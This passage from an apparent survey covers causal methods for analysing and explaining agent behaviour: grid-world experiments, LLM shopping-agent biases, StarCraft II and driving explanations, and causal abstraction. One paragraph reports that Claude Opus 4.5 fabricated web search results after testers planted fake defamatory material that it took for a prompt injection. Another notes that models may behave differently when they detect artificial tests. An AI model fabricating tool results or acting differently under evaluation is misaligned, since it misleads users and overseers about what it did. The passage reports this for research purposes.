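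A third experiment tests generalisation. Agent A learned to collect a reward anywhere in a square room, and agent B only in the southern quadrant. Both almost always succeed when the reward is in the south. When the analyst puts it elsewhere, A's success rate stays above 0.98, but B's falls to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. B's average over the four quadrants, about 0.61, would not show this pattern. Déletang and colleagues say B gets worse with distance from the south, which fits the result in the north but does not explain why B does better in the west than in the east.

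Sometimes the analyst has only a recording and can't rerun the agent. In the fourth experiment, two rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill, and one of the rooms' two gates opens at random. An unknown agent takes a red pill. To estimate which pill it would have taken if the other gate had opened, Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. Given the recording, the probability that it was the red-collecting type was 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken the red pill in the other room was 0.992.

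Nearly all of that confidence comes from assuming there are only two types. With a third, equally common type that takes red on the left and green on the right, a recording of an agent taking red on the left would give a probability of only about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues accept this and say that without a suitable population for comparison, nobody can make a meaningful counterfactual claim about an agent they can't rerun.

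The fifth experiment has two agents, red and blue, that step left or right at the same moment. One leads and the other imitates it, apart from an occasional random move (the published figures imply that the two fail to match about 11% of the time). No amount of watching them moves the probability that blue is the leader from 0.5. If the analyst forces red to go left and blue goes right, the probability rises to 0.82, because an imitator would rarely do that. If blue goes left, it falls only to 0.36, because a leader would also have gone left half the time. Repeating the test would show which one leads. If blue matched red's forced move ten times in a row, the probability that blue leads would be about 0.003.

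### The key and the door, one route at a time

The last experiment tests which causal path an influence takes. A reward lies behind a door that starts either open or closed, and a closed door needs a key. Agent A learned with both open and closed doors, while agent B learned only with closed ones. Both agents nearly always get the reward. When the door is closed, both take the key with probability 0.998. When it is open, A takes the key with probability 0.513 and B with probability 0.996.

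Déletang and colleagues wanted to measure how much the door D affects the reward R by way of the key K. They chained the two links together:

f(d) = Σₖ P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) × P(K = k | do(D = d))

Agent A gets the reward with probability 0.979 if the analyst gives it the key, and 0.497 if she withholds it. So:

- f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
- f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

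The difference is 0.234. For agent B the two values are 0.992 and 0.991, a difference of about 0.001. Déletang and colleagues conclude that the door affects reward through the key for agent A but not for agent B.

This conclusion holds, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret because the door also affects the reward directly. An agent can walk through an open door without a key. Pearl defined a path-specific effect for such cases in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, originally from 2001). The analyst changes the door's state only along the chosen causal path and keeps the original state along every other path. Here, the agent takes or leaves the key as if the door had changed, while the real door stays as it was.

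We can work this out for agent A from the published figures if we assume that half the doors start open and that nothing else, such as the key's location, affects both whether the agent takes the key and how much reward it gets. When the door is closed, the agent gets no reward without the key and about 0.96 with it, while an open door lets it get about 0.995 either way.

| Real door | Agent takes the key as if the door were | Probability of reward |
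| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Open | 0.995 |
| Open | Closed | 0.995 |
| Closed | Open | 0.49 |
| Closed | Closed | 0.96 |

The key route is worth 0.47 when the real door is closed and nothing when it is open. The formula's 0.234 is the average of these two values, weighted by how often doors start closed or open. If nine doors in ten started closed, the formula would give about 0.42 for the same agent.

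When there is a direct arrow, the formula doesn't give Pearl's path-specific effect. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, showed that an expression of the same form gives the average outcome when everyone keeps their actual exposure and only the intermediate variable responds as if the exposure had changed. It gives the result of actually changing the exposure only if there is no direct arrow.

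Closing the door lowers agent A's chance of a reward by 0.035 overall, because two opposite effects nearly cancel. The closed door directly lowers the chance by about 0.50, while the agent's key-taking raises it by 0.47. Since the door's starting state was random, the weak relation between door and reward is the true total effect, although Déletang and colleagues treat it as mere association.

### Eight combinations

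All six experiments use very small models. Each model has either three yes-or-no variables or one variable with four values and another with two, which gives eight possible combinations of values, not counting the unobserved common cause in the first maze. A thousand runs therefore give an average of 125 runs per combination. With 20 yes-or-no variables, a thousand runs would miss most combinations.

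A person also chose each variable, such as the position of a pill, to be easy to observe and change. Most of these agents had a memory layer of 128 units, but no model includes a node for it. The corridor experiment shows that agent a's memory carries the cue, but not how. Looking inside the network for the cue would be a different kind of experiment. The value "east" also groups several squares together, so agent B's 0.507 there might mean that it succeeds about half the time on every square, or always on some squares and never on others. Déletang and colleagues suggest dividing the room more finely to distinguish these possibilities.

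The researchers acknowledge that finding the right hypotheses and experiments takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that they did not know how to automate it. The floor in the T-maze was easy to spot by eye, but they don't expect this to be true in general. They also gave no confidence intervals. This matters most for rare failures, since an agent that never fails in 250 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 80.

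### Experiments on language-model agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on agents built from large language models. They built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions and randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". They then fitted a model of the agent's choices. In the model, each product's score is the sum of the effects of its features, and the agent is more likely to choose a product with a higher score.

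A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it, and the standard errors Allouah and colleagues report put that figure between roughly 3.1 and 3.7. The figure was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 preferred the leftmost column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the two on the right. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference, and the bias remained when the agent received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page.

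*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) addressed confounding in agents' product choices. A cheap product may differ from an expensive one in other ways, so an apparent preference for cheap products might be a preference for something else. When the experimenters made prices and ratings equal, the price effect largely disappeared, which suggests that the agents had been responding to the price itself. Many of the effects were 3 to 10 times as large as in people facing the same choices.

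These results can go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. All the models in their main experiments are now old, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the method can be used on any agent that chooses from a page. It works because the variables on a shop page, such as price and position, are already separate, as they are in a grid world, and a person can list them in advance.

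Agents that carry out long tasks are harder to study, because one early obstacle can spoil everything after it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) tests suspected obstacles for agents doing computer-security work by running the same task three times with the same environment seed. One run is left alone, one gets a "rescue" that removes or reduces the obstacle, and one gets a placebo at the same moment as the rescue. The placebo is sensible because any interruption might change what a language model does.

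The statistical test uses only pairs in which rescue and placebo ended differently. If there were eight such pairs and the rescue did better in all of them, the probability of a result this lopsided in either direction by chance would be 2/256, or 0.8%. The seed fixes the environment, but a language model's output usually still varies randomly. Such pairs are therefore good evidence about the obstacle's average effect, but weaker evidence about what would have happened in a particular run.

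### Automating the analyst

Déletang and colleagues could not see how to automate inventing hypotheses and experiments, but other AI agents now do part of this work. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and fakes the results of software tools. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try something else, much as an experimenter can rewind a grid-world simulator. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the model being tested does not remember the discarded part of the conversation.

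The documentation's example shows a weakness, though. The target responds to a user's message with concern and urges the user to talk to someone they trust. The auditor then rolls back the conversation, drops the detail about emptying the user's savings and asks for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. If the target now helps, either change could be the reason. This method is good for finding surprising behaviour, but it doesn't explain that behaviour well unless the auditor goes on to change one thing at a time.

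Evidence from November 2026 suggests that language models often fail to hold other candidate causes fixed while testing one. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) gives an agent a budget for buying observations and interventions, and asks it to find the direct causes of an outcome. Agents with larger budgets and better tools tested more candidates but still made this mistake. Even when told the right comparison to make, an agent was less accurate than a model that needed no such help. In the T-maze, an experimenter who made this mistake might move the pill and change the floor together, see the agent switch sides, and be unable to tell which of the two it follows.

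Another Anthropic project, CHIVE, tests explanations of a model's behavior. An automated pipeline takes a transcript, proposes an explanation of something the model did, and edits the input to check whether the model then behaves as the explanation predicts. For example, if misleading parameter names caused Google's model Gemma to make a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. This is a sound standard, but an explanation can only fail on the edits that a person or program tries.

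Other researchers use such edits to work out whether a worrying action has a worrying cause. *Model Incrimination* offers six practice environments for this, and each of its investigations starts by generating hypotheses. *Why did my model do that?* recommends reading the model's written reasoning first, but reports that careful changes to the prompt and the environment were the most effective way to uncover a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case where such tests are needed. Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers inserted fake defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. The model had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, but its behavior looked like deception. An analyst could separate the two explanations by inserting harmless material in the same way.

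Automated tests also introduce a confounder, because their scenarios are artificial and a model that detects this may behave differently than in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore adds measures to make scenarios more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* mentions a related criticism, that testers find alarming behaviour by searching for it, so their findings don't show how common it is elsewhere.

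*CAMO* (2026) also automates drawing the graph, but for whole populations of simulated agents, to find what drives group outcomes such as polarised opinions. Nobody knows the true graph in these simulations, so the test is whether the proposed graph ranks interventions that work above those that don't. A graph can pass this test with some wrong arrows, but it would still be useful to someone who wants to change the outcome.

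### Predicting what nobody can test

Some situations are too rare or dangerous to stage, so the analyst has to predict the agent's behaviour in them from what she has already observed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved how much can be predicted this way under favourable assumptions. They assumed that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its world and always takes the decision with the highest expected payoff in that model. They also assumed that the model is correct about the results of each decision in the environment where the analyst has observed the agent, and that she knows these results too. Someone then intervenes on a variable, the agent knows about the intervention, and the analyst has to predict what the agent will choose.

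Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient does well, and Z is a yes-or-no measure of blood pressure. There are five equally common kinds of patient. The AI is about to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table gives Y for each treatment as observed, and then with Z fixed at 1 under each of two models the AI might have.

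| Patient | Z | Observed: 0 / 1 | Model 1, Z fixed: 0 / 1 | Model 2, Z fixed: 0 / 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit everything the analyst has observed, but an AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The models agree about patients 1 and 4, whose Z was already 1, but can disagree about the other 60% because nobody has seen how those patients do when Z is 1.

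The same reasoning limits how much better or worse the AI might believe treatment 1 to be. Among patients whose Z was already 1, treatment 1 leads by 0.2, measured as a share of the whole population. The other patients make up 0.6 of the population, and either treatment could do better for all of them, so the AI might believe that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.4 or better by as much as 0.8. In a case like this, the analyst can rule out a treatment only if the other one's lead among the cases she has seen is larger than the share of cases she hasn't. Bellot and colleagues proved that their general version of this condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails, two models fit all the observations but lead to opposite choices.

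If the agent learns that something about a variable has changed but not how, the analyst can't rule out any decision. Small errors in the agent's model also widen the range. In the medical example, allowing the AI's probabilities to be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance, a standard measure) lowers the worst case for treatment 1 from −0.4 to −0.55. The analyst also can't tell from behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, because any behaviour is compatible with a belief that they are perfectly fair.

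Experiments like moving the pill narrow the range by letting the analyst observe the agent in more environments. If she could watch the AI treat patients whose Z had been fixed at 1, the example would have only one answer. The results also assume that she knows the agent's goal. If it has learned to pursue something that was merely correlated with Y in training, and she knows nothing about how the two are related, her observations don't rule out any behavior in the new environment.

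## Do causal graphs give people better explanations of an agent?

Someone who asks why an agent did something usually wants a sentence or two. A table of probabilities or a graph with a dozen nodes is little use, even if correct. Several research groups have therefore written programs that turn a causal model into short answers, and some have tested whether reading them helps people predict the agent's behavior better. Much of this work uses strategy games, in which the benefit of an action may appear only many steps later.

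### From action to reward in StarCraft II

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. Its main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train soldiers and attack each other. The paper reduces the game to four actions (build a supply depot, build barracks, train a soldier, attack) and nine state variables, such as the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and soldiers.

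The label on an arrow means that the link operates only when the agent takes that action. The number of soldiers, for instance, depends on the numbers of depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains a soldier. Each variable therefore has a separate equation for every action that affects it. An explanation takes three stages to produce:

1. A person draws the graph, deciding which variables affect which and through what action.
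2. While the agent trains, a program records the state before and after each action and fits the equations to these records by regression. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.
3. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the first variable the action changes to the variables that earn rewards.

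For the question "why build a supply depot?", the chain runs from depots to soldiers to destroyed enemy units and buildings, which the agent is rewarded for. Longer chains would overwhelm a listener, so the program keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. It would drop the second, third and fourth variables from a chain of six, but it drops nothing from the depot chain.

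The start of the causal chain gives the immediate reason for the action, and the end gives the goal. Psychologists have found that the goal is the most important part when people explain actions. Everyone gets the same explanation, whereas in Halpern and Pearl's definition a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows.

Answering a "why not?" question requires a comparison. For example, if the agent builds a depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks, the program starts from the current state and uses the fitted equations to estimate a state in which barracks would have been the better choice.

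| | Workers | Depots | Barracks | Soldiers | Destroyed units | Destroyed buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual state | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| State favouring barracks | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

The method then discards the values that are the same in both rows, leaving only the difference in the number of depots, one versus three. A template turns this difference into a sentence: building a supply depot is more desirable, so as to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

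The sentence leaves out the two numbers. A player would learn much more from "it has one depot and would build more barracks if it had three." The figure of three also comes from the fitted equations. The method never tests it by giving the agent three depots and checking whether it then builds barracks, as Déletang and colleagues would have done.

### Testing the model, then testing people

Madumal and colleagues first checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action, reasoning that a model that can't do this won't help a person either. Their program picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change at the next step. With the best of three regression methods, it was right 95% of the time in StarCraft II, 86% in CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 72% in LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and 57% in BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot). The robot's actions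 are continuous, which the model can't handle well.

These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. CartPole has only two actions, so random guessing would be right half the time, and Madumal and colleagues don't report how often always naming the agent's most common action would be right. The StarCraft II figure also depends heavily on the simplification to nine variables, which they acknowledge allowed simple linear equations to work.

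They then recruited 120 people online and divided them equally into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group got no explanations. Another got an older kind of explanation, which names a relevant variable that the action is likely to increase. The other two groups could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action, and got causal explanations with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. One of these groups got the standard version, and the other got a version that splits the actions more finely. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0.

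| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value compared with no explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| More detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | – |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The causal group also did better than the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). That comparison matters more because it shows the benefit didn't come simply from having something to read.

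Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing they could use. The causal explanations raised the score by about 2.4 points, a real but modest gain equal to correcting slightly more than one wrong answer. The extra detail didn't help, though the difference between the two causal versions is small enough to be chance (p = 0.735).

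People rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but their ratings of their own understanding and their trust in the agent didn't differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to build, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft II player. If it isn't, an explanation that raised trust in it would have been a bad one.

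### Why the agent chose the action

An action influence model is a model of the game, so it can show what an action is useful for but not whether the agent chose it for that reason. It would explain building a supply depot in the same way whether the agent plans ahead or builds one every two minutes regardless of what else is happening.

The same four researchers make this criticism of their own model in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They began by asking 30 people to explain the agent's behaviour in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned a future action that the present one makes possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, which makes ice possible, and the ice causes an accident. The later action in such a chain is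 the "distal" action of the title.

Their new system has three parts:

- a decision tree, which is a short list of yes-or-no tests that imitates the agent's choices;
- a recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes sequences, which predicts the later action that the present one enables;
- a graph of the kind used before, still drawn by hand, which removes variables that have no causal connection to the action.

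The program learns the tree and the network from recordings of the agent. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. The tree tests whether there are more than two barracks, so the program lowers the number to 1.99, just past the boundary, and the tree then predicts that the agent will build barracks. The agent can't have 1.99 barracks, but the result means that with two or fewer, it would probably have built another.

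This counterfactual is about the agent's choice, or at least the tree's imitation of it. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the old equations in all six test environments, with accuracies from 68% in BipedalWalker to 97% in StarCraft II. But when the tree is wrong about a third of the time, the explanations drawn from it may often be wrong too. Even a tree that always predicted the agent's actions correctly might select them in a different way.

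Ninety people then tried the explanations in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person saw all three, with a different kind of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario. In the first two scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they worked with the agent and chose their own next action. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal graph | Distal |
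| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack an enemy base | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Build something together | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in every task, but they clearly beat the plain causal graph only in the joint task. This may be partly because a distal explanation names an action that should come later, which nearly gives the answer when the question is what to do next.

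The middle column is a rather weak partial replication of the study of 120 people. The causal graph was significantly better than no explanation only in the attack scenario, the one the earlier study used. Even in that scenario, the p-value of 0.019 comes from a test that treats all 120 answers in each condition as independent, although each person gave four of them. A t-test on the same comparison gives a p-value of 0.056.

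In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) also object that action influence models need a graph in advance and a fixed list of separate actions. Their method extends the one that traces a planner's action through its value equations. It gets closer to the agent's actual reasons, but the StarCraft II agent has no such equations to trace. One of their user studies examined whether people's preferences among explanations depend on how much control they have over a self-driving car.

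### Learning the graph from data

Drawing the graph by hand is feasible for nine variables, but the paper on distal explanations acknowledges that it may not be for larger problems. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023), a program finds the arrows. For each current variable and each variable one time step later, the program runs a statistical test of whether the current variable still helps to predict the later one when all the other current variables are known. If it does, the program draws an arrow between them. It doesn't have to work out the arrow's direction, because causes come before effects.

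A neural network for each later variable then learns how strongly that variable depends on each of its causes under a given action. The program ignores the weak links. Because the strength is a function of the action, one network can cover every action, including continuous ones such as a spacecraft's throttle. To explain a decision, the program simulates the next few steps with the agent's policy and follows the arrows from the present state to the rewards.

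Yu and colleagues learned a causal graph for a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent gets a point for each soldier it trains within 15 minutes. The graph correctly showed that barracks require a supply depot, that soldiers come from barracks and that everything costs money. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that serve as money. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so its records contained too little evidence of the effect.

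Such a gap can be useful, since it points to something the agent had little chance to learn. But a missing arrow means only that the test found no effect in the data. In Yu and colleagues' spacecraft example, the program found no causes for whether the craft comes to rest, and they conclude that coming to rest isn't an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion seems too strong, because an agent can care about an outcome that rarely appears in its recordings.

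The method has one advantage over fitting a graph to an already trained agent. In the StarCraft II exercise, the agent trained partly on experience simulated by the causal model, so the explanations come from the same model that the agent learned from. But the agent's policy is still a separate network, and the graph doesn't show how that network uses its input.

People also still choose the variables. The game's interface provides hundreds, and Yu and colleagues kept six. In a small artificial environment where they knew the true causal links, the method recovered them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90% for a version that skipped the statistical tests. They don't report any tests with people.

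*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, October 2026) applies a faster method to MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid where each player controls many units at once. It argues that attaching actions to a causal graph's arrows gives trivial explanations in such games. Attacking units can do little except attack, so the graph always has an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base", and anyone watching the game can see why.

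They instead use counts of each type of unit, chosen by experts on the game. For every pair of counts, a statistical model produces a range of estimates of how raising one would change the other while the rest stay the same. The program draws an arrow if the middle 95% of these estimates fall on the same side of zero. The estimates are causal only if the variables include everything relevant, which is a strong assumption when they include counts and the elapsed time but not the units' locations.

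The resulting models predicted 86% of actions correctly in a small version of MicroRTS, compared with 80% for a decision tree, although the tree did better in CartPole. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour and don't claim that the graphs reveal its internal reasoning.

Eight experienced strategy game players tested the system. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly when they could see the graph for the current situation, compared with four out of eight when they saw earlier game states and feature importance scores instead. If we treat the 16 answers as independent, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

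One expert's comment is perhaps more informative than the scores. The graph had a negative arrow in each direction between the agent's ranged units and its heavy units, and the expert couldn't make sense of them until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off. Both types of unit cost resources, so building more of one leaves less for the other. A causal arrow normally suggests that one thing acts on another, but these arrows probably reflected how the agent spends its budget.

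Similar methods are spreading beyond games. Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, learned a structural causal model of a simulated mobile phone network, including the agent's rewards, and used it to explain why one control decision brings a higher reward than another. They found that the model closely matches the simulated network's behavior. A good explanation needs this accuracy, but accuracy doesn't guarantee that an engineer who reads the explanation will understand the agent.

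*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, uses a weaker standard, which is whether an agent's explanations stay consistent across similar situations. Explanations from a learned causal model vary 82% less than random ones. Almost any method should beat random explanations on this measure, and one that gave the same explanation every time would get a perfect score.

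### Explaining behaviour over time

In all these games, the agent's reasons may lie several steps in the past. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Rödling, Zečević and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier method, structural causal explanation, to such cases. The method needs a graph whose arrows are marked positive or negative, and it compares each variable with its average.

The program's standard example is Hans, who is old, eats well, and has poor health and poor mobility. Health has a positive effect on mobility and Hans's health is below average, so the program writes that his mobility is poor *because of* his poor health. Good nutrition should have improved his health, so the program writes that his health is poor *although* his nutrition is good. It then explains each cause in turn the same way. The new version repeats this across time steps and merges steps that have the same explanation,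 so a reader gets "for the past three years" instead of three sentences.

Rödling and colleagues applied it to CoinRunner, a simple two-dimensional game. The player gains points for collecting coins and for running into an enemy after picking up a power-up, but running into the enemy without the power-up ends the game. They programmed an agent called Killer to fetch the power-up, attack the enemy and then head for the goal. They recorded 500 games and used standard algorithms to learn the graphs. They specified by hand that there should be three graphs, depending on whether the power-up and the enemy are still present.

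The agent follows a script, so the right answer is known in advance. When asked why the agent is chasing the enemy, the program lists several reasons: it was already chasing the enemy, it has not yet hit the enemy, the power-up is no longer available, and it collected the power-up earlier. The last is the real reason in the script. The first is true but explains very little, much like citing the value of an agent's memory. Continuing behaviour is always easy to predict from what the agent was just doing, so a method that ranks causes by how well they predict will tend to put such answers near the top.

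The method assumes that effects are linear, and Rödling and colleagues treat the learned graphs as causal for the demonstration. They compare the method's output with that of other explanation methods on the data about Hans, but the comparison involves no human readers.

### Explaining a self-driving car without a fixed graph

Traffic is harder to draw as a graph than a board with six variables. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues against using a structural causal model for traffic because a graph that includes every relevant factor is hard to read, can grow too large to handle, and may need rebuilding whenever the situation changes. The paper's system, CEMA, requires only a simulator that can predict how the scene might develop.

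In one CEMA scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued, using the car's own planner and a range of possible goals for the other drivers. The car changes lanes in some of these simulations but not others.

To find the purpose of the manoeuvre, CEMA compares the car's average rewards in the two groups. The largest difference is in the time to reach the destination. To find what prompted the manoeuvre, CEMA fits a statistical model that uses the other vehicles' behaviour to predict whether the car changes lanes. If a passenger asks why the car is changing lanes, she is told that this will save time. If she asks why it saves time, she is told that the vehicle ahead will be slower, and if she asks why again, that the vehicle ahead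 will brake and turn right.

Because the simulations run the car's own planner, CEMA's explanations describe what this car would have done, which action influence models leave out. But the simulator varies the other driver's goal, and a driver who wants to turn right will both brake and turn. CEMA may therefore be unable to distinguish a response to the braking from a response to the turning, as with the floor and the pill in the T-maze.

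Gyevnar and colleagues chose the features by hand, such as whether a vehicle is accelerating, slower than the car, or stopped. With 20 vehicles there were 180 features, and CEMA still identified the main causes. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) instead keeps a structural causal model. Its method learns what each vehicle appears to be trying to achieve, and compares the real scene with a counterfactual version to find links between the actions of different vehicles.

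To compare CEMA with people, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, but the difference was not significant. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled, the gap was 0.22 points and significant. Matching the best explanations from ordinary people is a respectable result, but the participants only rated the explanations and did not have to predict what the car would do.

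Half of the participants answered questions about trust before reading the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who had read them, a small but statistically significant difference. They had read human explanations together with CEMA's, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA's alone. Since the car drove sensibly in all four scenarios, the study can't show whether the explanations would also have raised trust in a car that drove badly.

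## When can many small facts be treated as one causal variable?

The StarCraft II graphs use variables such as the number of soldiers, which leave out each soldier's position and health. Any readable model of a complicated system has to combine details like this. Doing so is sometimes harmless, but it can also produce a variable whose effects nobody can state. The standard example of such a variable comes from medicine.

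### Total cholesterol

Blood carries two main forms of cholesterol: LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine a population in which each person's level of each form is either low or high. The risks below come from their paper, the shares are derived from their figures, and the levels (in milligrams per decilitre) are only for illustration.

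| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100 | 150 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 150 | 250 | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Among people whose total cholesterol is 200, the risk is 0.61, compared with 0.48 in the whole population. But bringing everyone's total to 200 might not produce a risk of 0.61, because setting the total means setting HDL and LDL, and the risk depends on the level of each. With 50 of HDL and 150 of LDL the risk is 0.8, and with 100 of each it is 0.1. So do(Total = 200) has no single effect, and Spirtes and Scheines call it an ambiguous manipulation.

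A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the drug on trial brings total cholesterol to 200 through high HDL, the trial gives a risk of 0.1, and the data don't show that another drug might give 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines prefer an answer that reflects the ambiguity, such as the whole range of possible risks, an average weighted by how likely each route is, or "can't tell". *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that diet experiments contradicted each other in this way, with some finding that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others finding that it reduced it.

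"Make the agent more cautious" can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a company scores a file-managing agent's caution by adding up the checks it makes before acting and the tasks it declines. Extra checks prevent accidental deletions. Declining to run backups also raises the score, but it causes more files to be lost. Two teams that raised the score in these different ways could reach opposite conclusions about whether caution protects files, and each would be right about the change it made.

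### Intervening, then summarising

Rubenstein and colleagues give a test for whether a coarse model agrees with a detailed one. It uses two functions. The function τ summarises a detailed state, for example by adding LDL to HDL. The function ω matches each allowed intervention on the detailed model with an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model Y is an *exact transformation* of the detailed model X if, for every allowed detailed intervention i,

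τ(P[X | do(i)]) = P[Y | do(ω(i))]

On the left, the analyst intervenes on the details, lets the system run and summarises the result. On the right, she summarises the intervention first and applies it to the coarse model. Both must give the same probabilities. Total cholesterol fails this requirement because the two ways of reaching 200 are the same intervention on the right but have different results on the left.

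The matching function ω has to meet two further conditions. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, or nobody could carry it out. Also, if an analyst can extend a detailed intervention by fixing more variables, she must be able to extend its coarse counterpart too. Suppose a coarse variable, Sum, is X₁ + X₂, and X₁ is normally 1. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. This breaks the second condition, because the second step only adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model the analyst would have to undo do(Sum = 1) before applying do(Sum = 0).

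Here is a case that passes and a small change that makes it fail. A robot has two internal signals, a and b, which set the speeds of its wheels:

- Left = a + 2b
- Right = 2a + b

An analyst replaces the two signals with their average, and the two wheel speeds with theirs. Each signal adds three times its value to the combined speed of the wheels, so the average speed is always three times the average signal. Then someone rewires the left wheel so that it ignores b, giving Left = a. The table shows three ways to set the average signal to 2.

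| a | b | Original wheels (left / right) | Original average speed | Rewired wheels (left / right) | Rewired average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 4 / 8 | 6 | 4 / 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 / 6 | 6 | 2 / 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 / 4 | 6 | 0 / 4 | 2 |

Setting the average signal to 2 has the same effect on the original robot's speed however the analyst does it, but for the rewired robot the effect depends on how the analyst sets the individual signals. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of the first result for any number of linear causes and effects, provided that each cause contributes equally to the total and that the analyst sets all the causes together.

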